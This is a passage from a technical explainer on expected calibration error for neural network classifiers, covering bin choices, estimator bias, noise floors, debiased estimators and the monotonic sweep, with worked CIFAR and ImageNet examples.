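| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.014 | 0.00196 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1,500 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.027 | 0.00486 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 7,000 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.084 | 0.01008 |
| Total | 10,000 | | | | 0.130 | 0.01740 |

Binned ECE is 0.130, and the binned $L_2$ error is $\sqrt{0.0174}$, or about 0.132. The two are close because the gaps are similar in size. The largest gap is 0.18. The top bin has only the third-largest gap, but it contributes 0.084 of the 0.130 because it holds 70% of the images.

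Some papers and textbooks use variants of this formula. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* defines a "calibration error" that adds up the gaps without weights. In the example it would be 0.54, which is not an average gap and would probably change if the number of bins changed. Roelofs and colleagues describe another variant, which compares each image's own confidence with the accuracy of its bin. If half the images in a bin have confidence 0.62, half have 0.78 and 70% of the predicted labels are right, the usual formula gives a gap of zero and this variant gives 0.08. Roelofs and colleagues show that this variant never gives a smaller value than the usual formula.

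The maximum can behave very differently from the two averages. When Guo and colleagues recalibrated their CIFAR-10 ResNet with a method that averages over many sets of bins, ECE fell from 4.6% to 0.54%, but the maximum rose from 33.78% to 72.64%. A bin's weight times its gap cannot exceed the ECE, so the bin with the 72.64% gap held at most about 75 of the 10,000 test images, and possibly only one or two. Guo and colleagues warn that the maximum seems very sensitive to the choice of bins and is less suited to small test sets.

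### When the choice of bins does not matter

If a classifier is overconfident in every bin, binned ECE is simply its average confidence minus its accuracy. The absolute value signs then change nothing, and the sum becomes

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\left(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Z_i.$$

If a classifier is overconfident in every bin, ECE is average confidence minus accuracy, because $n_m \text{conf}_m$ is the sum of the confidences in a bin and $n_m \text{acc}_m$ is the number of correct predictions. Adding these over all the bins gives the totals for the whole test set, wherever the boundaries are. In the example, the average confidence is 0.8515 and the accuracy is 0.7215, so ECE is 0.130. Any other bins would give the same ECE, provided the classifier was still overconfident in each of them. If a classifier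 is underconfident in every bin, ECE is accuracy minus average confidence.

Binned ECE is always at least the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy, because positive and negative gaps partly cancel in that difference but not in ECE. If the accuracy in the top bin of the example were 0.99 instead of 0.85, the difference would fall to 0.032, but ECE would be 0.060. With a single bin for all the images, ECE would also be 0.032.

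This inequality also bounds the average confidence of published models. The ResNet of Guo and colleagues has an accuracy of 72.17% and an ECE of 16.53% on CIFAR-100, so its average confidence is at most 88.70%. It is exactly 88.70% if the model is overconfident in every bin.

*Confidence Calibration with Bounded Error Using Transformations* (2021) reports ECE with five different numbers of bins. These are its results for a 110-layer ResNet before and after temperature scaling:

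| Dataset | Temperature scaling | 5 bins | 10 bins | 30 bins | 50 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | before | 0.0450 | 0.0457 | 0.0458 | 0.0462 | 0.0474 |
| CIFAR-10 | after | 0.0066 | 0.0079 | 0.0098 | 0.0123 | 0.0150 |
| CIFAR-100 | before | 0.1422 | 0.1422 | 0.1423 | 0.1423 | 0.1425 |
| CIFAR-100 | after | 0.0072 | 0.0074 | 0.0122 | 0.0156 | 0.0264 |

Before temperature scaling, the number of bins makes almost no difference on CIFAR-100, as expected if the network is overconfident almost everywhere. After temperature scaling, ECE is 3.7 times as high with 100 bins as with five. The remaining gaps between confidence and accuracy are small and probably differ in sign, so ECE depends on which images share a bin. Some of the increase is also likely due to chance, because accuracy in a small bin is a noisy estimate.

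The number of bins therefore matters most in comparisons between well-calibrated classifiers. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet with five bins, temperature scaling alone has an ECE of 0.0072, while temperature scaling combined with isotonic regression (which fits a rising step function) has an ECE of 0.0147. With 100 bins, the combination has a slightly lower ECE than temperature scaling alone, at 0.0257 against 0.0264.

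### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

Equal-width bins cover equal ranges of confidence, so with 15 bins each is about 0.067 wide. Equal-mass bins, also called "adaptive", "uniform-mass" or "equal-frequency" bins, hold equal numbers of predictions. To make 15 of them, a researcher sorts the 10,000 test predictions by confidence and cuts the list into groups of 666 or 667. The bins then have nearly equal weights, so ECE is practically the unweighted average of the gaps.

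The choice matters on CIFAR-10 because accurate networks give most images a very high confidence. A calibrated classifier with 95% accuracy has an average confidence of 0.95, which is 0.05 below the maximum of 1. Each prediction with a confidence under 0.9 is more than 0.1 below the maximum, so fewer than half of the predictions can be under 0.9. At 99.5% accuracy, fewer than 5% can be. An overconfident classifier has a higher average confidence at the same accuracy, so its limit is even lower.

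With ten equal-width bins, the highest-confidence bin for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 of Gupta and Ramdas holds nearly 92% of the predictions. Its gap is about 0.01, so it contributes about 0.009 to ECE. A bin of 100 images with a gap of 0.2 would contribute only 0.002. This weighting is correct for an average over images, but it means that ECE mostly reflects calibration when the network is nearly certain and is of little use for checking its confidence in doubtful cases.

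Equal-mass bins divide the crowded region more finely and the sparse region more coarsely. With ten equal-mass bins, the lowest bin would hold all of this network's predictions with confidence below 0.9 and a few above it, and the other nine would lie between 0.9 and 1. Within the lowest bin, overconfidence at 0.5 could cancel underconfidence at 0.8. The bin boundaries would also differ between networks, unlike equal-width boundaries. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-mass bins nevertheless gave estimates closer to the true calibration error.

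### How far the choices change a ranking

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) tested how much these choices affect conclusions. It used 32 measures of calibration error, one for each combination of five two-way choices: the type of bin, $L_1$ or $L_2$, whether to use only the top label, whether to treat each class separately, and whether to ignore very small probabilities.

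They then used each measure to rank eight recalibration methods on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the ranks of three methods under the four measures that use only the top label, pool all classes and keep every probability. Bootstrap histogram binning is a form of histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in a bin of held-out images. Matrix scaling applies a fitted linear transformation to the logits.

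| Measure | Temperature scaling | Bootstrap histogram binning | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-width, $L_1$ (ECE) | 1st | 2nd | 4th |
| Equal-width, $L_2$ | 1st | 3rd | 6th |
| Equal-mass, $L_1$ | 5th | 1st | 4th |
| Equal-mass, $L_2$ | 5th | 1st | 2nd |

Temperature scaling ranks first of the eight methods with equal-width bins and fifth with equal-mass bins. The same predictions can therefore support either ranking. The results are for one network and have no error bars, so some of the differences in rank may be due to chance. One sign of this is that, with equal-mass bins and $L_1$, the methods in sixth and seventh place swap when probabilities below 0.01 are ignored. Ignoring them cannot affect a top-label measure on CIFAR-10, where confidence is never below 0.1.

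Nixon and colleagues also ran two tests of consistency. In one, they ranked the recalibration methods with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins and computed the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In the other, they ranked ten CIFAR-10 models with the same architecture by different measures and checked how well the rankings agreed. Each figure below is an average over all the measures that share the property.

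| Property | Agreement across numbers of bins | Agreement between measures |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-width bins | 0.368 | 0.578 |
| Equal-mass bins | 0.593 | 0.508 |
| $L_1$ | 0.535 | 0.431 |
| $L_2$ | 0.425 | 0.605 |

They recommend equal-mass bins and $L_2$, but the evidence is mixed. Equal-mass bins did better when the number of bins changed but worse on agreement between measures. $L_2$ did worse when the number of bins changed but better on agreement, except on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where $L_1$ measures agreed with one another more. A consistent measure can also be inaccurate, because it can produce the same wrong ranking every time. The tests are therefore better evidence that the choice of bins and norm matters than that any particular choice is right.

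Top-label measures were especially sensitive to the number of bins. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.357, compared with 0.604 for measures that use the probabilities of all classes. Nixon and colleagues also constructed an extreme case in which a classifier is wrong about all 450 images it gives a confidence of 0.52 and right about all 550 images it gives a confidence of 0.58. With ten equal-width bins, all the predictions share one bin, where the average confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so ECE is 0.003. With 15 equal-width bins, a boundary at 0.533 separates the two groups and ECE is 0.465.

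ECE also tends to be lower for methods tuned with a similar measure. Nixon and colleagues chose the temperature by minimising a calibration measure instead of log loss. On CIFAR-10, the average ECE was 0.0097 for measures with equal-width bins and 0.0175 for measures with equal-mass bins. ECE itself uses equal-width bins, so the lower value does not show that equal-width bins produce better-calibrated networks.

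Plotting ECE for a range of bin numbers, as Gupta and Ramdas do, shows whether the order of the methods changes with the number of bins.

### How ECE became the standard measure

ECE was first defined for binary classifiers. Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) introduced it and the maximum calibration error in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, using ten bins. Later papers usually cite their *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015) for ECE, which repeats the definitions. The 2015 experiments used logistic regression, support vector machines and naive Bayes on 30 real datasets, and no deep networks. Neither paper specifies whether the ten bins should have equal widths or equal numbers of predictions.

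The ECE of Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues compares the predicted probability of the positive class with the frequency of that class. It differs from top-label ECE even with two classes. In the two-disease example, top-label ECE is zero. If there are no other diseases and disease 1 is the positive class, the predicted probabilities of disease 1 are 0.6 and 0.4 and its true frequencies are 0.2 and 0, so their ECE is 0.4.

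Guo and colleagues brought ECE to networks with many classes in 2017 by applying it to the top label, with 15 equal-width bins. ECE was their main measure of calibration, and their main table compares seven sets of ECE values across image and text datasets. They put the maximum calibration error, log loss and test error in the supplement. Later researchers had a good reason to report the same measure when comparing a new method with temperature scaling.

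ECE is also convenient because it needs only each prediction's confidence and whether the predicted label was correct. It summarizes the reliability diagram, which researchers were already drawing, as one number in an easily understood unit. A lower log loss or Brier score, by contrast, can come from better refinement instead of better calibration.

In 2022, Roelofs and colleagues described ECE with 15 equal-width bins as the most popular measure of calibration error. They prefer to read the E as "estimated", because the binned formula is not a true expectation. The use of ECE has also spread beyond image classification. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery*, a study of neural networks that predict the activity of molecules, calls the $L_1$ distance the most frequently used calibration error. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) still recommends ECE as the default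 for comparing models.

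## Why binned ECE can be too low or too high

Binned ECE can be lower or higher than the population ECE. Each bin groups images with different confidences, so overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin and make the estimate too low. A finite test set also produces chance gaps between confidence and accuracy, which can make the estimate too high.

The binned population error separates the two effects. It is the value binned ECE would reach with the same bins and an unlimited supply of test images. If $w_m$ is the share of all images whose confidence falls in bin $m$, and $g(p) = p - a(p)$ is again the gap at confidence $p$, then

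$$L_1^{\text{bin}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m \left| E\left[g(\hat{p}) \mid \hat{p} \text{ in bin } m\right] \right|.$$

This quantity differs from the population ECE only because of cancellation, and binned ECE differs from this quantity only by chance.

### Gaps that cancel within a bin

The binned population error never exceeds the population ECE. The proof uses Jensen's inequality: a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. The absolute value is convex, so in every bin

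$$\left| E\left[g(\hat{p}) \mid \text{bin } m\right] \right| \le E\left[\,|g(\hat{p})| \mid \text{bin } m\right].$$

Multiplying both sides by $w_m$ and adding over the bins gives $L_1^{\text{bin}} \le L_1$. Kumar and colleagues prove the same inequality for every exponent $r \ge 1$. For ECE, the two sides are equal if the gap never changes sign within a bin. For the $L_2$ error, they are equal only if the gap is constant within each bin, so any variation within a bin makes the binned $L_2$ error too low, even if the network is overconfident everywhere.

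By the same argument, splitting a bin never lowers the binned population error. Going from 10 to 20 equal-width bins splits every bin, so the error stays the same or rises. Going from 10 to 15 moves some of the boundaries, so the error can fall.

Kumar and colleagues construct an extreme case of cancellation in which all confidences are spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51, inside a single bin. Every prediction in the lower half of that range is correct, and every prediction in the upper half is wrong. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.5, so the binned error is 0. But the true accuracy at each confidence is either 0 or 1, so it differs from the confidence by at least 0.49.

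Narrower bins do not rule this out. For any bins chosen in advance, the construction puts a block of correct predictions followed by a block of wrong ones in each bin, in proportions that match the bin's average confidence. A real network is very unlikely to behave like this. The example proves only that a low binned ECE does not guarantee a low true calibration error without some assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence.

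### A test on real networks

To see whether binning hides error in practice, Kumar and colleagues used different numbers of bins to measure the calibration of two 16-layer convolutional networks (VGG16). One network classified CIFAR-10 and the other ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. They first recalibrated each network with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the confidences. They then used separate images to choose equal-mass bins and to measure the $L_2$ error.

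| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | 93.1% | 64.3% |
| Images for recalibration | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Images for choosing the bins | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Images for measuring the error | 8,000 | 25,000 |

The measured error rose with the number of bins on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it was about 0.02 with 15 bins, and Kumar and colleagues concluded that the true error was at least twice as large. ECE also rose with the number of bins on ImageNet, for both equal-width and equal-mass bins. On CIFAR-10, the error bars were too wide to tell whether ECE rose.

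Some of the rise may be noise, because each bin adds roughly $v/n$ to the squared error by chance, where $v$ is the bin's accuracy times one minus its accuracy and $n$ is the total number of images. On 25,000 images, a perfectly calibrated classifier with 64.3% accuracy could therefore show an $L_2$ error of up to about 0.012 with 15 bins and 0.030 with 100. Kumar and colleagues do not mention correcting for this when they describe the test. They compute confidence intervals by resampling the test images, which shows how much the estimate varies but does not remove its bias. The test is therefore good evidence that the result depends on the number of bins, but weaker evidence about how much error 15 bins hide.

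### Why no estimator works without an assumption

Estimators that don't use bins face the same difficulty. Suppose two classifiers both have confidences very close to 0.5. Each prediction of the first is right with a probability equal to its confidence, so its ECE is zero. For the second, the range of confidences is split into a trillion intervals, and one coin toss per interval decides whether all the predictions in it are right or all are wrong, so its ECE is about 0.5.

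A test set of 10,000 images will almost certainly contain no two images from the same interval, so the results look like 10,000 coin tosses for both classifiers. Any estimator therefore gives the same average answer for both, and that average must be off by at least 0.25 for one of them. A larger test set does not remove the problem, because the intervals can be made smaller still.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, make this precise for the squared error by adapting a theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues. Suppose a classifier can produce every confidence in some interval around $c$. Then for any estimator and any sample size, there is a distribution of images and labels for which the average estimate misses the true squared error by at least $c(1-c)/2$, which is 0.125 at $c = 0.5$.

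The usual way to rule out such cases is to assume that the accuracy curve is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that when confidence changes by some amount, accuracy changes by at most $L$ times that amount. The gap between accuracy and confidence can then vary by at most $(1+L)w$ within a bin of width $w$, so cancellation can lower the bin's measured calibration error by at most that much. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proves that, under this assumption, binned ECE converges to the population ECE if the number of test images goes to infinity first and the bin widths then shrink to zero.

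The order in which the number of images grows and the bin width shrinks matters. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier has confidences all very close to 0.9, and the bins are so narrow that each image has its own. The gap between confidence and accuracy in a bin is about 0.1 for the 90% of images classified correctly and 0.9 for the rest, so binned ECE is about $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, however many images there are.

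Chatterjee and Barber make a weaker assumption, which limits the gap's total up-and-down movement $V$ as confidence goes from 0 to 1. Under this assumption, their bin-free measure lies within $(V+1)/n$ of the true squared error. They consider the assumption mild because standard classifiers usually learn smooth or monotone functions. Kumar and colleagues object that nobody can verify smoothness from data. The assumption is reasonable for a trained network, but 10,000 test images cannot confirm it. A classifier that reports only a few distinct confidences avoids the problem, because each bin can hold a single value.

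### The noise floor

Sampling noise raises binned ECE because the absolute gap between accuracy and confidence cannot be negative. If a perfectly calibrated classifier assigns confidence 0.8 to all 100 images in a bin, it gets 80 right on average, but the number varies between test sets with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = 4$. The number differs from 80 by about 3.2 on average, so the average absolute gap is about 0.032 although the true gap is zero.

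The noise floor is the average binned ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier. Its derivation has three steps:

1. In bin $m$, the number of right labels follows a binomial distribution. The difference between accuracy and confidence averages zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{v_m/n_m}$, where $v_m = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{accuracy})$.
2. If the bin is large enough, this difference is approximately normal. The absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ averages $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.80\sigma$.
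3. Binned ECE gives the bin a weight of $n_m/n$. Multiplying by the weight and adding over the bins gives

$$\text{noise floor} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sqrt{n_m v_m}.$$

*Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) derives the same formula. Its rule of thumb for the normal approximation is that the bin should have at least five expected right predictions and at least five expected wrong ones. The formula slightly overstates the noise when confidences vary within a bin, because the average of $p(1-p)$ over the images is then a little less than $v_m$.

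The table applies the formula to two invented test sets of 10,000 images. Both calculations assume a perfectly calibrated classifier and ten equal-width bins, the lowest of which is empty.

| Assumed case | Top bin | Each of the other eight bins | Noise floor | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to CIFAR-10 | 9,200 images, 98% accuracy | 100 images, $v = 0.22$ | 0.41% | 0.11 points |
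| Similar to CIFAR-100 | 5,000 images, 97% accuracy | 625 images, $v = 0.20$ | 0.81% | 0.20 points |

For the CIFAR-10 case the calculation is

$$0.798 \times \frac{\sqrt{9{,}200 \times 0.0196} + 8\sqrt{100 \times 0.22}}{10{,}000} = 0.798 \times \frac{13.4 + 37.5}{10{,}000} = 0.0041.$$

The 800 images outside the top bin make up 8% of the test set but contribute about 74% of the noise floor. The floor is higher for CIFAR-100 because many more images have middling confidences, where it is harder to foresee whether each prediction will be correct. The last column gives the spread of binned ECE across test sets.

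Four times as many test images would halve the noise floor, while more bins would raise it. If every bin in the CIFAR-100 case were split evenly into ten, the floor would rise from 0.81% to about 2.6%. *Mixed neural posterior estimation* contains a real example, from a network that infers the settings of a simulated queue. With 1,000 test cases, ECE rose from 0.025 with five bins to 0.059 with 50, almost entirely because the noise floor rose from 0.019 to 0.056.

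### Why the floor cannot simply be subtracted

Noise adds much less to ECE when the true gap is large. Return to the bin of 100 images, and keep the standard deviation of its accuracy at 0.04:

| True gap | Average measured gap | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 0.04 | 0.047 | 0.007 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | less than 0.001 |

Any chance deviation increases the measured gap when the true gap is zero, but when the true gap is 0.10, chance increases the measured gap about as often as it decreases it, and the two effects balance. Subtracting the full noise floor from the ECE of a badly overconfident network would therefore make the estimate too low.

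No correction can remove the bias entirely. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun et al., 2026) proves this for a two-class classifier that always predicts a probability of 0.5. If the true frequency is $\theta$, the calibration error is $|\theta - 0.5|$. The average value of any estimator based on $n$ labels is a polynomial in $\theta$ of degree at most $n$. The graph of $|\theta - 0.5|$ has a corner at 0.5, and no polynomial has a corner, so no estimator is right on average for every $\theta$. The squared error $(\theta - 0.5)^2$ is a polynomial, so its bias can be corrected exactly.

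This result is less discouraging than the one for continuous confidences, because with a single repeated confidence the estimate still converges to the true value as the test set grows.

### Simulations with a known true error

Nobody knows the true calibration error of a real network, so Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias of binned estimates on simulated data. They started from ten public sets of network outputs. Eight came from four networks, each trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: a ResNet-110, a second ResNet-110 trained with randomly skipped layers, a Wide ResNet and a DenseNet. The other two came from ImageNet networks. For each set they took these steps:

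1. They fitted a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, to the confidences. They also fitted a rising curve for accuracy as a function of confidence.
2. They computed the true $L_2$ error from the two curves.
3. They generated synthetic test sets by drawing confidences from the first curve and marking each prediction right with the probability given by the second.
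4. They computed the binned error on 1,000 such test sets and subtracted the true error from the average.

The simulated classifiers only roughly match the real ones. The four real CIFAR-10 networks had binned errors between 6.1% and 6.7%, but the simulated ones averaged between 8.1% and 8.8%. For all four CIFAR-100 networks, the simulated values were 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points too low. The bias figures are still valid for the simulated classifiers because their true error is known, and most of their confidences are high, as is typical on CIFAR.

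The binned estimate of ECE could be too high or too low, depending on the number of bins and images. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated classifiers and generally shrank as the true calibration error grew, as the single-bin calculation suggests. With 5,000 images, the equal-width estimate for a perfectly calibrated classifier could still be 2 percentage points too high. With 200 images, an estimate of 12% could correspond to a true calibration error of 5% or 8%, depending on the distribution of confidences.

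Equal-mass bins consistently had less bias than equal-width bins in estimating the $L_2$ error. Roelofs and colleagues attribute this to the lower equal-width bins, which contain too few samples to estimate accuracy well. The advantage may not hold for ECE. *Mixed neural posterior estimation* found that equal-mass bins gave systematically higher noise floors for ECE.

The formulas for the two kinds of noise can explain the disagreement. Noise adds about $v_m/n$ per bin to the squared error, regardless of how many images the bin holds. In the CIFAR-10 case above, eight of the nine occupied bins have a high $v_m$, and the noise adds up to 0.000178, or an $L_2$ error of 1.3%. With ten equal-mass bins, only the lowest-confidence bin would have a high $v_m$. If its $v_m$ is 0.24 and accuracy in the other nine bins is 98%, the total falls to 0.000042, or an $L_2$ error of about 0.6%. But the noise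 floor for ECE would rise slightly, from 0.41% to 0.44%.

### How small an error can a test set detect?

Roelofs and colleagues also asked how many images it takes to tell a miscalibrated classifier from a perfectly calibrated one. They set the rate of false alarms at 5% and counted how often the test missed a real error. Detecting an $L_2$ error of 2% took more than the 10,000 images in a CIFAR test set. With fewer than 500 images, the test reliably detected only errors above 10%.

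These limits are too pessimistic for ECE on CIFAR-10. The simulation spread confidences evenly between 0 and 1, but a CIFAR-10 network assigns most images a confidence near 1, so its accuracy is much less noisy. In the CIFAR-10 case above, the ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier averages 0.41% with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, so an ECE of 0.5% would be no evidence of miscalibration, but an ECE of 2% would be overwhelming evidence.

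### "Underestimates" and "overestimates"

Kumar and colleagues write that binning underestimates calibration error, while Roelofs and colleagues stress that binned error is too high for well-calibrated classifiers. These statements are compatible. Both compare binned error with the true error, but the first uses the binned error that unlimited data would give, and the second uses the average estimate from a finite test set.

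Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, put the two inequalities side by side:

$$L_1^{\text{bin}} \le L_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad L_1^{\text{bin}} \le E\left[\widehat{L}_1\right].$$

Both inequalities hold because averaging gaps before taking their absolute values lets positive and negative gaps cancel. The average is over the confidences in a bin in the left inequality and over possible test sets in the right one. Neither inequality determines whether the average estimate is above or below the population ECE.

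Two classifiers based on the CIFAR-10 case show that binned ECE can be too high or too low. The first is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is zero, but its binned ECE averages 0.41%. The second differs only in the top bin, where half the images have a confidence of 0.97 and half have 0.99, and the accuracy is 98% for both halves. Its population ECE is $0.92 \times 0.01 = 0.92\%$, but the gaps of one percentage point cancel within the bin, so its binned ECE also averages about 0.41%, less than half the true value.

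Overestimation seems to be the more common problem for classifiers that are already close to calibrated. Berta and colleagues tested estimators on 176 two-class classifiers for tabular data, with test sets of about 950 to 9,600 examples. They fitted a model of the true frequencies to separate data and drew new test labels from it, so they knew the exact calibration error, which had a median of 0.012 in $L_1$. Like binned ECE, some of the estimators fit and evaluate the accuracy curve on the same examples, and most of these were too high in 69% to 98% of the simulated test sets. Yet they ranked the eight classifiers on each dataset by $L_1$ error better than the paper's own method did. An upward bias changes a ranking little if it affects all the classifiers similarly.

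Both errors are small for a network that is overconfident at every confidence level, because the gaps between confidence and accuracy do not cancel and most are large compared with the noise. A network's binned ECE therefore usually has a much smaller relative error before recalibration than after.

### The best number of bins

More bins hide less error but add more noise, so the best number is a compromise. Futami and Fujisawa derive an upper limit on the average distance between binned ECE and population ECE. For $M$ equal-width bins and a Lipschitz accuracy curve, it is

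$$\frac{1+L}{M} + \sqrt{\frac{2M \ln 2}{n}}.$$

The first term limits the effect of cancellation, and the second limits the effect of noise. Their sum is smallest when $M$ grows in proportion to $n^{1/3}$, and it then shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$. Halving the limit therefore takes eight times as many test images and twice as many bins. The same rates hold for equal-mass bins. Futami and Fujisawa add that smoother accuracy curves do not improve the rate for binning, although other methods could benefit from them.

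The theory covers the $L_1$ error of binary classifiers, and therefore top-label ECE. But the formula is a worst-case bound and a poor guide to choosing the number of bins. With 10,000 images and $L = 1$, the bound is smallest at about 49 bins, where it is still 12%, many times the ECE of a typical recalibrated network. With ten bins, the noise term alone is 3.7%, compared with a noise floor of 0.41% in the CIFAR-10 case. In their experiments, Futami and Fujisawa set the number of bins to $n^{1/3}$, rounded down, which would give 21 bins for a CIFAR test set.

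In *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, Hanada and Futami (2026) obtain the same rates for test sets labeled by fallible annotators, plus a third error term for uncertainty about how often each annotator is wrong. Uncorrected label errors generally bias ECE, and a larger test set does not remove that bias.

In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the best number of bins also grew with the test set, but it varied between classifiers. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with evenly spread confidences, it was four or fewer, because there were no gaps between confidence and accuracy for wide bins to average out. No fixed number is therefore best for every network, and the best number for a given network can't be calculated because its true accuracy curve is unknown. Roelofs and colleagues propose a "monotonic sweep", which chooses the number from the test data. Debiased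 estimators instead keep the number fixed and subtract an estimate of the noise.

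## Better binned estimates, confidence intervals and tests

Chance adds a predictable amount to the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The amount depends only on the accuracy in the bin and the number of images there, so researchers can estimate it from the test results and subtract it. Meteorologists did this first, in 2012 papers by Bröcker and by Ferro and Fricker. Kumar and colleagues applied their correction to neural networks as the debiased estimator of the squared $L_2$ error:

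$$\widehat{L}_2^{\,2} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\left[(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)}{n_m - 1}\right].$$

The correction works because noise adds the same amount, on average, to a squared gap whatever the true gap is. If the true gap in a bin is $g$ and chance shifts the measured accuracy by $\varepsilon$, the measured squared gap is $g^2 - 2g\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2$. The middle term averages zero, and $\varepsilon^2$ averages $a(1-a)/n_m$, where $a$ is the true accuracy. On average, $\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)$ is slightly smaller than $a(1-a)$, and dividing by $n_m - 1$ instead of $n_m$ corrects this.

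If a bin of 100 images has an accuracy of 0.50 and an average confidence of 0.55, the squared gap is 0.0025. The correction is $0.25/99$, also about 0.0025, so subtracting it leaves approximately zero. The gap is no larger than noise would typically produce. With 1,000 images and the same gap, the correction would be 0.00025, and 0.00225 would remain.

Before rounding, the result for the bin of 100 images is −0.000025. Some negative values are unavoidable because the estimates for a perfectly calibrated classifier must average zero over all possible test sets. Reporting a negative result as zero is sensible for a single network, but it brings back some upward bias. Anyone averaging over several test sets should therefore average the squared values, including the negative ones, before taking a root.

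The correction matters most for well-calibrated networks. In the five-bin example of a badly overconfident classifier, it lowers the $L_2$ error only from 13.19% to 13.16%. For the perfectly calibrated classifier similar to CIFAR-10, it removes, on average, the whole apparent error of 1.3%. It does not recover gaps that cancel within a bin, so the corrected value still estimates the binned population error.

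### How many test images the correction saves

Kumar and colleagues proved that the correction reduces the number of images needed to estimate the squared error to within 50%. This number grows in proportion to the number of bins $M$ without the correction, but in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ with it, apart from logarithmic factors. Going from 10 to 100 bins therefore takes about three times as many images with the correction, rather than about ten times as many.

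The difference arises because noise adds a positive amount in every bin, and these amounts accumulate. After the correction, some bins are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier has 100 bins of 100 images each, with accuracies near 95%. Noise adds about 0.000475 to the estimated squared error, which corresponds to an $L_2$ error of 2.2%. The corrected estimate of the squared error averages zero and typically varies by about 0.00007.

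The theorem requires each bin to hold at least half of an equal share of the predictions. Equal-mass bins meet this condition if the test set is large enough, but equal-width bins on CIFAR-10 usually don't. The advantage also fades for very large test sets because, with a fixed number of bins, the errors of both estimators eventually shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

To test the estimator on CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues used 3,000 of the test images to recalibrate a VGG16 network separately for each class. They treated the other 7,000 as the whole population, so they knew its exact binned error. They drew 1,000 smaller samples from it and compared the two estimates with the known value. With 100 bins per class, the debiased estimates were much closer. With 10 bins the results were mixed, although the debiased estimator avoided the worst errors. The experiment counts chance gaps among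 the 7,000 images as real, so it does not show how the estimators behave when the true error is nearly zero.

The choice of estimator can also affect which model a researcher selects. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Kumar and colleagues looked for the most accurate probabilities with a calibration error below 1.5%. With the debiased estimator, they could use a recalibration method with 100 bins, but with the uncorrected one they could use only 15, which gave a 13% higher mean squared error.

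### Absolute gaps are harder to correct

Because the noise in an absolute gap depends on the unknown true gap, Kumar and colleagues can only approximate the correction for ECE. They simulate new accuracies for each bin from a normal distribution centred on the observed accuracy, and average the absolute gap over the simulations. They estimate the bias as this average minus the measured gap, and subtract it. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, replace the simulation with faster numerical integration.

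In the bin of 100 images, the average simulated gap is 0.058, so the estimated bias is 0.008 and the corrected gap is 0.042. The squared estimator reduces the gap in the same bin to zero. The absolute version corrects too little because it treats the measured gap as the true one, and noise adds little to a gap of that size.

For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the simulated noise adds to the noise already in the test set. The two are independent and equally large, so the average simulated gap is $\sqrt{2}$ times the noise floor, and the correction removes only $\sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 41%, of the floor. Kumar and colleagues call the correction a heuristic and prove no guarantee for it, but it brought top-label ECE estimates closer to the known value in their CIFAR-10 experiment.

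### The monotonic sweep

Roelofs and colleagues take a different approach and let the test data determine the number of bins. Their monotonic sweep assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises:

1. Sort the test predictions by confidence.
2. Divide them into two equal-mass bins and compute the accuracy in each.
3. If no bin has a lower accuracy than the bin before it, add one to the number of bins and divide the predictions again.
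4. Stop at the first number of bins for which accuracy drops somewhere, and go back to the previous number.
5. Compute the usual binned error with that number of bins.

If accuracy drops from one bin to the next even with only two bins, the method uses a single bin. It assumes that a drop in accuracy is probably noise caused by bins that are too small.

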